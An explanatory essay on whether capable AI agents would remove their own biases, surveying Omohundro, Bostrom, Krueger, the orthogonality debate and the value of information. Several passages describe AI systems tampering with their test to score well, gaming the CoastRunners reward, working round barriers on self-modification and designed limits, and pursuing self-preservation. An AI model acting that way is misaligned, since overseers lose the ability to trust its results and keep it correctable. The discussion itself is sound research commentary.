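# Would capable goal-directed AI agents remove their own biases?

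## The claim that capable agents would correct their own biases

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. According to one of the older arguments in the field, a capable system with a goal would find and correct the biases in its own thinking once it could rework its reasoning, because biased reasoning makes the goal harder to reach. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Alignment researchers have since argued over how widely it applies. The answer matters to anyone who hopes a system will correct its own prejudices, and to anyone who relies on a built-in limitation to control it.

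### The terms

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on his paper, Omohundro (2009) uses a chess-playing robot as an example. He allows the system any internal design, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, as long as it acts in the world to achieve its goal.

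Expected utility is the usual way to make "how well it expects" precise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weight each result by its chance and add them up: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. The general theory replaces money with utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, and replaces the true chances with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act a,

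EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in a state, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest total. It can behave as if it did so without any such sum appearing in its code, and for the purpose of prediction the behaviour is what counts.

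A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard. Suppose an agent habitually underrates its luck and puts the chance of heads at 0.2. It values the bet above at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.2, so it declines and gives up an average of £3 each time the bet is offered. Its estimate is biased relative to the true odds. If the agent's goal is to make money, the bias is also a goal-relative error, which is a feature of an agent's reasoning that makes it less successful at its own goal. An agent with no use for money could have the same bias without being less successful at its goal.

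An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a goal the agent already has. In Bostrom's example, people rarely want to file a tax return for its own sake, but filing avoids trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own later reasoning or goals, most obviously by rewriting its code, or by building a successor. It also includes a workaround Omohundro imagines, in which a system averse to editing its source code runs a new layer of software on top and makes its changes there.

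### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro begins by observing that an agent's changes to itself have lasting effects. Most actions bring a benefit once, whereas a better algorithm or a faster rate of learning improves every later decision. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) makes the same point about efficiency, since a system uses resources to make an improvement once but benefits from it over its whole lifetime. A system that plans far ahead therefore has a strong reason to look for ways to improve itself, and a strong reason to do so carefully, since a botched change might permanently alter its goals.

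Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of economics, to explain what would count as an improvement. In his summary, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, and update its credences by the rules of probability, or it will be open to exploitation, which means losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His simplest case is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. Incoherent beliefs can also lose an agent resources. An agent that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. The two tickets cost £1.20 and pay £1 in total, whatever the weather. Economists call such a set of bets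 a Dutch book.

Other agents have an incentive to find weaknesses of this kind and profit from them. Market competition pushes firms and traders towards more rational behaviour, and natural selection does something similar when one species preys on the predictable mistakes of another. But these pressures act only on mistakes that a competitor is exploiting now, so a flaw that nobody has found yet causes no loss and can persist indefinitely.

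The argument applies to AI in particular because a system that can inspect its own structure need not wait for somebody to exploit its weaknesses. It can look for those that an opponent might one day use, or that might waste its resources even without an opponent, and repair them in advance. This foresight would remove weaknesses more thoroughly than selection does elsewhere. Omohundro concludes that such a system has an incentive to eliminate all of its irrationalities, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and that the process ends in the rational agent of economic theory.

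Omohundro (2008) presents the tendency of capable agents to correct their own biases as a "drive" rather than a law, meaning that it will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He is pessimistic about counteracting it, though. If changing its own code would serve a system's goal, an operating-system barrier around that code is one more problem for the system to solve. He also points to people, who cannot rewrite their brains but have developed cognitive behavioural therapy, hypnosis and a wide range of drugs and exercises to improve themselves. This comparison is suggestive at best, since many people take no interest in any of these methods.

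The theorem covers less than the word "irrationalities" suggests. It concerns whether an agent's preferences and beliefs are consistent with each other, and many of the biases that people worry about are consistent but mistaken. The coin pessimist is an example. Its probabilities of 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails add up to 1, so no bookmaker can construct a set of bets that is certain to take its money, but it keeps losing out because it is wrong about coins. If that agent has a reason to correct itself, the reason comes from Omohundro's opening premise about lasting improvements, not from the theorem.

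The theorem needs four conditions on preferences, which Bales sets out. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence requires that a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for the sake of the best. Philosophers have constructed exploitation arguments for the first three conditions, but nobody has produced one for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. That looks odd, but the agent's preferences never lead it into a guaranteed loss.

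Bales ends up with a weaker claim that seems about right: the pressure to avoid exploitation pushes advanced systems towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, though not necessarily closely. He doubts that this pressure would come from self-modification, and prefers to base his argument on how developers, market selection and AI tools make systems competent.

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent is already rational enough to treat its irrationality as a problem. A perfect maximiser would care about every avoidable loss, however small, but it would have nothing to fix. An agent that is only partly rational may ignore small losses or fail to connect them with their cause.

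A blunter objection appears in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University. The post argues that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers gave it, so the drives never arise. That is convincing for an ordinary chess engine, whose only options are legal moves. But Omohundro has in mind systems that can run code, buy computing time or edit their own instructions, and the objection does not apply to those, so the disagreement is mostly about which machines his argument describes.

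### Bostrom's version

Bostrom writes of instrumental reasons rather than "drives", a word that suggests a psychological pull of the sort people feel. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists cognitive enhancement among these goals, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whether that is curing disease or counting grains of sand. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons it has.

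The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose the agent could learn how the fair coin will land before deciding whether to bet. It would accept on heads and decline on tails, so its expected gain would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = £5 instead of £3, which makes the information worth £2. In formal models of this kind, the value of information is never negative, and it is zero when the information would not change any decision. Bostrom warns that these models make assumptions that often fail in practice, such as that other agents cannot see what the agent knows.

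Bostrom's claim has limits that Omohundro's mostly lacks. Some incoherence is harmless, and some forms of enhancement don't help with the agent's goal. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. If thinking uses a lot of resources, an agent may even do better with less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. At the other extreme, Bostrom describes an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, and says cognitive enhancement would have enormous instrumental value for it. Most agents presumably fall between these extremes.

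Many humans make no effort to become more rational, and some knowingly trade mental sharpness for pleasure, which seems to count against the claim that capable agents would correct their own biases. In the discussion of *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post assessing Omohundro's paper, one commenter replied that this is no counterexample. The commenter argued that rationality is an instrumental good, and that instrumental goods are meant to be traded for things one wants for their own sake, just as someone who spends money on a trip to Tahiti may still have been working for money. The reply is fair, but it weakens the claim. If a sufficiently attractive alternative can outweigh the reason to be rational, then showing that an agent has that reason does not show that it will act on it.

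### Rationality as a fixed point

Another argument for this conclusion is based on where repeated self-modification would end. Given the chance, each possible agent would either turn itself into another agent or stay as it is. After enough changes, the sequence should settle at a fixed point, an agent that no longer wants to change (or at a small group of agents that keep turning into one another). The features that survive are reflectively stable, meaning that an agent that has them and could change them would choose to keep them.

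Hyperbolic discounting illustrates why the fixed points of self-modification might be rational agents. In this pattern, the pull of a reward rises steeply as it comes near. A hyperbolic discounter prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives it takes the £100. If it foresees this reversal, it has a reason now to bind its later self or change how it discounts, which would make it more consistent over time. Irrational fixed points also exist, such as an agent with a strong aversion to correcting any of its quirks. Supporters of the argument regard such cases as contrived and much rarer than the rational ones, and expect most self-modifying systems to end up rational unless someone designs them otherwise.

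The argument is weakest where it relies on counting fixed points. Even if irrational ones are rare among all possible agents, the outcome depends on where a system starts and which fixed points it can reach from there, and developers do not pick starting points at random. A company that wants an assistant to leave its own settings alone will train it to be averse to changing them, even though such an aversion looks contrived in theory. The argument also assumes that the agent regards its oddities as flaws. The hyperbolic discounter is a favourable example because its later choices so clearly frustrate its earlier ones.

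### The convergent rationality thesis

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger named the general idea the convergent rationality thesis, which holds that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. Krueger suspected that many disagreements in AI safety came from differing views of this thesis, with one camp taking it almost for granted and many machine-learning researchers regarding it as a confusion.

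Krueger's example is a supervised learner, a program that learns to label examples and is scored on accuracy. Some examples are ambiguous, so skill at labelling alone can't bring the score to 100%. The learner could reach 100% by tampering with the test so that every remaining example belonged to a single class. A strong form of the thesis implies that a learner with enough capacity, under enough pressure to score well, would eventually do this. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learners don't tamper even when they can. When a commenter asked for an instance, he cited unpublished work and a similar experiment with short-sighted reinforcement learners, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

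Krueger thinks imperfectly rational agents will sometimes seek to become more rational, but that self-improvement may not take them past certain limits. He compares this with counting. Repeatedly adding one to a number gives ever larger finite numbers but never infinity, and an agent might likewise never reach a certain level of rationality unless it starts out beyond it. Designers can also make a system short-sighted or give it a flawed model of its environment. If such flaws lasted, they would offer a way to keep powerful systems controllable.

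He does not count on it. Systems can get around a limitation without editing themselves, and the discussion under his post includes an example from OpenAI's work on simulated robots. The control program had no internal memory, but the researchers believed it sometimes stored information in the position of the robot's arms.

Other comments on the post suggest that this process might remove some biases and keep others. One commenter describes an agent that is perfectly rational except for an unshakeable built-in belief that 51 is prime. (It is 3 × 17.) If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build the belief in, because it thinks any intelligent system will work out unaided that 51 is prime. The error disappears even though the agent never noticed it. Another commenter observes that an agent that at every moment cares only about the next hour would create a successor that cares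 only about the first hour after its own creation. The successor's hour is fixed instead of moving forward with time, but it still cares about nothing outside a single hour. The commenter imagines the successor aeons later, in control of the universe, putting all its resources into time travel and into worrying that its clock is wrong.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the thesis is true only to the extent that people build goal-directed agents. A route planner like Google Maps is useful and has no tendency to become a goal-directed agent. Shah did not find this reassuring, since he expected people to build goal-directed agents deliberately, as the best-understood way to get things done. He also rejected the expected utility theorem as support for the thesis, because one can invent a utility function that any given behaviour maximises.

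Krueger answered that he meant something separate from human incentives. Designers can restrict the hypotheses that a goal-directed, highly competent agent is able to consider, and the thesis implies that the agent would tend to break out of the restriction. Krueger and Shah did not fully agree on what "rational" adds to "competent at pursuing a goal". Krueger thought there might be something irrational in a system that plans for a million years and ignores everything afterwards. To Shah, it sounded perfectly rational, with an unusual preference. They did agree that an agent is less rational if its horizon keeps sliding forward, so that it always cares about only the next five seconds and keeps overturning its own plans. Much of the dispute is about whether a given limitation is a defect in the agent's reasoning or part of what the agent is trying to do.

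One commenter thought that even a 1% chance of the thesis being true was enough for most of its consequences for strategy to follow, and that anyone whose safety plan requires it to be false should give a strong argument that it is. Krueger agreed that a flat verdict of true or false was the wrong goal, but preferred to put effort wherever it reduces risk fastest, which can mean working on approaches that nobody can prove safe. The commenter's point is useful for planning against disaster, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular agent would remove a particular bias, because at a 1% chance of removal the bias would very probably remain.

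Whether a capable agent would correct a particular bias depends first on whether the bias is an error by the standard of the agent's own goal or part of that goal. If it is an error, it matters how much it hinders the agent, whether correcting it would hinder the agent more, and whether the bias also brings some benefit. It also matters whether the agent could recognise the bias and would then risk changing itself. Social biases may not be errors by the standard of the system's goal at all. The answers to these questions need checking against what current AI systems do.

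## Telling an error from a goal

The first step is to name the standard the bias departs from, because a system can fall short of somebody else's standard while doing exactly what it is trying to do. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) recommend that anyone who calls a system biased should say which standard it breaks and whether breaking it is undesirable in that context.

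One classification divides most AI biases into three types. An error bias is a systematic mismatch between a system's picture of the world and the world itself. A process bias is a departure from an ideal procedure, such as the rules of logic or probability. An inequality bias is unequal treatment of people or data points from different groups. One case can belong to several types. In one example, a hotel concierge knows that all practising doctors have medical licences, notices that many guests have them, and concludes that these guests are practising doctors. Most are actually researchers attending a conference. The concierge's faulty logic is a process bias, and the resulting false belief is an error bias.

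Knowing what a bias consists of helps predict whether an agent would remove it. The bias may be a false belief, a method of choosing that serves the agent's goal less well than another would, or a preference that conflicts only with other people's values. For example, an employer who simply doesn't want colleagues from a certain group is unfair, but he isn't mistaken about what he wants.

Only false beliefs and faulty methods can be goal-relative errors, and not all of them are. For example, the belief that 51 is prime does no harm to an agent that never has to factor it. Final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, can't be goal-relative errors, but other preferences can rest on false beliefs. An agent might avoid a supplier only because it thinks the supplier's parts break, and that belief may be false.

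The inequality biases that Waters and Honenberger describe can come from any of these sources. In their example, a food charity's stated rule is to rank emergency requests by need and then by distance from its stores, but a review finds that requests from certain places went to the bottom of the list however urgent they were. Suppose software does the ranking. It might have outdated information that the roads to those places are closed, which is a false belief. It might sort requests by postcode before need, which is a faulty method if its goal is to meet the greatest need. Or someone might have given it the goal of serving other places first. The list could look the same in each case. Software that could rework its own reasoning would have a reason to correct the road information or the sorting, but no reason of that kind to change the goal.

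### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

The coin pessimist described earlier puts the chance of heads at 0.2, so it values the bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails at −1.2. A second, indebted agent knows the coin is fair, but its debt falls due only on tails, so money matters more to it then. A pound is worth 0.4 units of utility to this agent after heads and 1.6 after tails. It also values the bet at 0.5 × (0.4 × 10) + 0.5 × (1.6 × −4) = 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so both agents decline.

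The two agents also agree about every other bet on this coin. For a bet that brings x pounds on heads and y pounds on tails, where a loss is a negative number, the pessimist calculates 0.2x + 0.8y. The indebted agent calculates 0.5 × 0.4x + 0.5 × 1.6y, which is the same. Calculating expected utility involves multiplying credence by utility, and an observer can infer only the product from an agent's choices. Yet only the pessimist has an error to correct. It gives up an average of £3 each time it declines the original bet, and would gain by its own standard if it corrected its estimate.

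Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what the person does in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into a policy π, a rule for how to act in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π is enough to prove this. So without assumptions about the planner, an observer can't rule out any goal from the person's behavior.

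Any policy π is consistent with several pairs of a reward function and a way of choosing actions. The agent could want nothing and follow π mechanically. It could choose perfectly and have a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. In this sense, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Or the agent could dislike everything it does and choose the worst option every time.

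These explanations seem absurd, but neither more observation nor a preference for simple theories eliminates them. The proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations it has never met, so there is nothing left to observe. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and the absurd pairs are among the simplest. For any sensible pair, the pair with the opposite goal and the opposite planner also takes about as long to describe. The result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and they admit that nobody has a settled definition of one.

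People nevertheless routinely attribute goals and mistakes to each other, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Anyone who judges an AI agent also needs such assumptions, and they are worth stating openly because those that work for people may not work for a machine.

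### Practical tests

One test is to give the agent better information. If the coin pessimist sees a long run of tosses with about as many heads as tails, it should start to accept the bet, while the indebted agent should keep declining. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he does have them. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would normally reveal her goal, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion already relies on many normative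 assumptions about people.

The information test can mislead whether or not the agent's behaviour changes. If behaviour stays the same, the agent may have a preference that the facts don't affect, or a faulty method that stops it learning from them. If behaviour changes, the agent may have corrected an error, but it may instead have found a better route to the same unpleasant goal or worked out that somebody is assessing it.

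Higher stakes can expose mistakes caused by haste, because they give an agent more reason to think carefully, but they don't expose a confident false belief. If both sums in the original bet are a hundred times larger, the pessimist and the indebted agent each get 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × (−400) = −120, and both still decline. A change of behaviour also doesn't prove that there was an error, because most preferences can be outweighed. Someone who avoids a shop because they dislike the owner will probably go in if it is the only place that sells a medicine they need.

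An observer can also show the agent its own record. After a hundred refusals, the coin pessimist has given up about £300 and should regard that as a loss. The indebted agent can view the same record without regret, since by its own values each bet was worth −1.2. But reactions to a record depend on how someone presents it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about which choice between gambles was rational, and some participants changed their minds. Other research found that changing the order of questions altered how people assessed their own values.

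Self-reports from current AI systems are even weaker evidence. In the summer of 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. The answer was better memory and a finer sense of people's emotions. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give this answer little weight because language models will also generate claims about being hungry or having been on holiday with an ex-wife.

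### An agent's own idea of a flaw

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Omohundro, expect AI systems to improve themselves once they can, but they reject the hope that this would make the systems kinder. An AI that fixes its flaws, they write, will do so "according to its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw.'" A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined is likely to become more dangerous, because he was never trying to be kind.

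They accept that many people become kinder as they grow wiser. They suggest this is because people often feel both spite and a wish for harmony, and wiser people tend to settle the conflict in favour of harmony. An AI might instead have to settle a conflict between whatever makes it invent facts and whatever makes it encourage a user's delusions, using other drives that are just as strange. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either. Self-correction could also remove traits that people value. For example, a system with something like human curiosity might replace it with a colder calculation of what each piece of information is worth.

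The details about drives are guesswork, but the main point does not depend on them. Correcting something means bringing it closer to a standard, and an agent that changes itself will use a standard it already has. But that standard may include other people's opinions. If part of a system's goal is to treat users in ways they consider fair, then a preference of the system's that users consider unfair is an error by its own standard.

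### Whether intelligence would expose a bad goal

Yudkowsky and Soares's position relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom described in the same 2012 paper that set out instrumental convergence. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, a position on one leaves the other open. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, which begins with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Both are claims about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from this modest claim to a much stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

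Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. Human general intelligence also includes the ability to ask whether the end is worth pursuing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than a win. Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who warn about AI risk assume that such a system could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent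 agent would discover a bad goal in much the same way as it discovers a false belief, and might remove both.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the system could consider all of these thoughts but wouldn't necessarily accept them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The claim that keeping a promise is "better" depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false when keeping and breaking the promise lead to the same number of wins. If it means "causes less suffering", the system can agree and carry on as before, since reducing suffering is not its goal.

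Häggström applies the same reasoning to a change of goal. An AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, so it will almost always keep its present goal. He allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the new goal, and promise a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximiser would then switch, because switching would result in more paperclips.

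Häggström concedes that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal like maximising paperclips is possible. Some of these views have wide support among philosophers. The philosopher Leonard Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the belief in objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation or reason to do it.

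Dung argues that internalism offers less protection than it seems to. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone, but describing its words this way would not prevent the killing. Dung therefore separates skill at moral reasoning, which a superintelligence might well have, from the motivation to act on it. This also answers Müller and Cannon, since an agent can be able to revise its goals and still have no motive to do so.

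That reply works best for an agent with one clear goal. Müller and Cannon also list "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" among the thoughts that the Go system supposedly can't reach, but an agent doesn't need morality to accept this one. Conflicting goals can make an agent waste resources by its own standards, so it has an instrumental reason to reconcile them.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, builds on this kind of consistency. He points out that most goals are vague. An AI told to maximise paperclips would have to know whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody is left to use. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn its final goal. This seems impossible, because if the AI revises the goal for a reason, it is applying a deeper standard that was its real goal all along,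 and if it revises the goal for no reason, it isn't learning. Petersen's solution is coherence reasoning, in which the agent adjusts its beliefs and provisional goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

He illustrates incoherence with Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows she will care when Tuesday arrives and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her preference is odd to outsiders, and it also frustrates her own plans, which gives her a reason to change it.

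Petersen then tries to argue from coherence to ethics. Because software can copy itself, an AI that plans ahead has no sharp line between its future self and a successor that shares its goals. It would also see its designers as predecessors whose intentions help to define its own goal, and it would find no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's. He suggests that reconciling all those goals is close to ethical reasoning. The step from the AI back to its designers is the weak one, because an AI could know exactly what they intended and regard that as a fact about its history, much as people can understand what evolution selected them for without adopting it as their aim. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30%, and he makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in full.

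The first half of his argument is more useful for judging a particular agent, because people usually give AI systems vague instructions. Until an agent has settled what its goal includes, a bias may be neither an error nor part of the goal, and the agent could come to treat it as either. Häggström, crediting Armstrong, mentions a similar intermediate possibility in which repeated revision leads to one of a limited number of final goals, depending on the agent's starting point.

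*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even so, an intelligent agent may have values that other people dislike. In his summary of the debate, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is only weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals, because the Nazis persecuted many of the scientists who left.

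Present methods of building AI suggest the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. Dung notes that they can choose almost any reward and still produce a highly skilled system. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. It got better at collecting points without treating them as the wrong thing to collect. But this is a narrow skill in a simple game, and a system's reward may differ from the goal it ends up with. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce much broader abilities with an equally wide range of rewards, and whether ability is also independent of goals in systems trained in other ways. Unless it turns out that these things are not possible, an observer with good grounds to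 think a bias is part of an agent's final goal should not expect greater intelligence alone to remove it.

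## Estimating what a bias costs the agent

Even when a bias is an error by the agent's own standard, the agent has little reason to correct it unless it makes the agent less successful, which happens only when the bias changes a choice. Suppose a gamble pays +100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, and the agent overstates the chance of success by 0.15. If the true chance is p, the gamble is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100 on average, so the agent should accept when p is above 0.5. If the true chance is 0.4, the agent believes it is 0.55 and accepts, expecting to gain 10, but loses 20 on average. If the true chance is 0.6, the agent believes it is 0.75 and expects to gain 50. It gains only 20 on average, but an accurate agent would also accept, so the bias doesn't reduce its gains. If the true chance is 0.3, the agent believes it is 0.45 and correctly declines.

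The bias therefore matters only when the true chance is between 0.35 and 0.5. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 15% of the agent's gambles fall in that range. The average loss on those gambles is 15, because the loss shrinks steadily from 30 at 0.35 to zero at 0.5. Across all its gambles, the agent loses an average of 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 per gamble to the bias. A bias of 0.3 would change twice as many decisions and double the average loss on each, so the average loss across all gambles would rise fourfold to 9. Small biases usually do little harm because they change only close decisions, where the wrong choice loses little.

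An observer who wants to estimate how much a bias harms an agent should therefore compare the agent's decisions with and without the bias, rather than its beliefs. A program that overrates every job applicant by ten points will still pick the same ten people for interview, but one that overrates only some of them may pick different people, even if its average error is smaller.

A small bias can be expensive if an opponent chooses the gambles. An opponent who knows the agent is optimistic can offer only gambles with a true winning chance of 0.36. The agent believes the chance is 0.51, accepts every gamble and loses 28 on average each time. A small bias can also be expensive if the agent decides how much to stake, because then even a slight error changes the decision. In a series of even-money bets with a winning chance of p, an agent's money grows fastest if it stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of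 its money each time. If the true chance is 0.6, that fraction is 20%, and the money grows by about 2% a round. An agent that believes the chance is 0.75 is still right to bet, but it stakes 50% and its money shrinks by about 3% a round.

### Why free information never hurts an ideal agent

The optimistic agent can't see how much it loses through its bias. When it accepts a gamble with a true chance of 0.4, it thinks the decision was worth 10 to it. To find the loss, it would need information, such as a record of how often gambles of this kind succeed. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent, so looking is always permissible by such an agent's own standard. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931,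 and that Frank Ramsey did so in a note he never published.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates the idea with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.50, and the agent should not bet. But horse A has a three-quarters chance of winning in rain, horse B has the same chance in sunshine, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. After hearing an accurate forecast, the agent can bet on the horse that does better in that weather, which has an expected value of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = $0.25. The agent can work this out before hearing the forecast, so it should listen.

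The general proof has three steps. Let a* be the act the agent would choose now. Let E stand for any answer the agent might receive, Cr(E) for its credence that it will receive E, and EU(a | E) for the expected utility of an act a once the agent has learned E.

1. Whatever the answer is, the agent then chooses the act that is best by its new credences. By those credences, that act is at least as good as a*, so max EU(a | E) ≥ EU(a* | E).
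2. This is true of every answer, so it remains true after weighting each answer by its chance and adding up: Σ Cr(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ Σ Cr(E) × EU(a* | E).
3. The right-hand side is equal to EU(a*), because an act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible answer.

The left-hand side is the value of learning before choosing, so learning first is at least as good as choosing now. It is strictly better if the agent gives some credence to an answer that would make another act better than a*. By the same reasoning, if the optimist only ever met chances above 0.5, a record of its past gambles would be worthless to it, because nothing it learned would change what it did.

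Good's result concerns what the agent can expect in advance, and learning something true can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they would stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, going out is worth an average of 10, and they go. If it is actually windy, they get 6, when they would have got 8 by not finding out. But before they asked whether it was raining, they had a two-thirds chance of going out for an average of 10 and a one-third chance of staying in for 8. That averages about 9.3, which is more than the 8 they would get without asking.

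The proof depends on several assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility and has a precise credence for each possibility. It gives up nothing to get the information, and getting it doesn't change the available acts or their results, which excludes cases where other people react to what the agent knows. Everything the agent learns is true, and exactly one of the possible answers is true in each possibility. The agent is also certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means that its credence in a claim after learning E will equal its earlier credence in that claim supposing E.

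### When an agent has reason not to look

The philosopher Lara Buchak dropped the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she showed that gathering more evidence is sometimes a poor way for an agent to pursue its goals, because the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the likely benefit. In her theory of risk, an agent values an act by starting with its worst possible result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², the agent is cautious and values a 50% chance of $10 at 0.5² × 10 = $2.50, so it would much rather have a certain $5.

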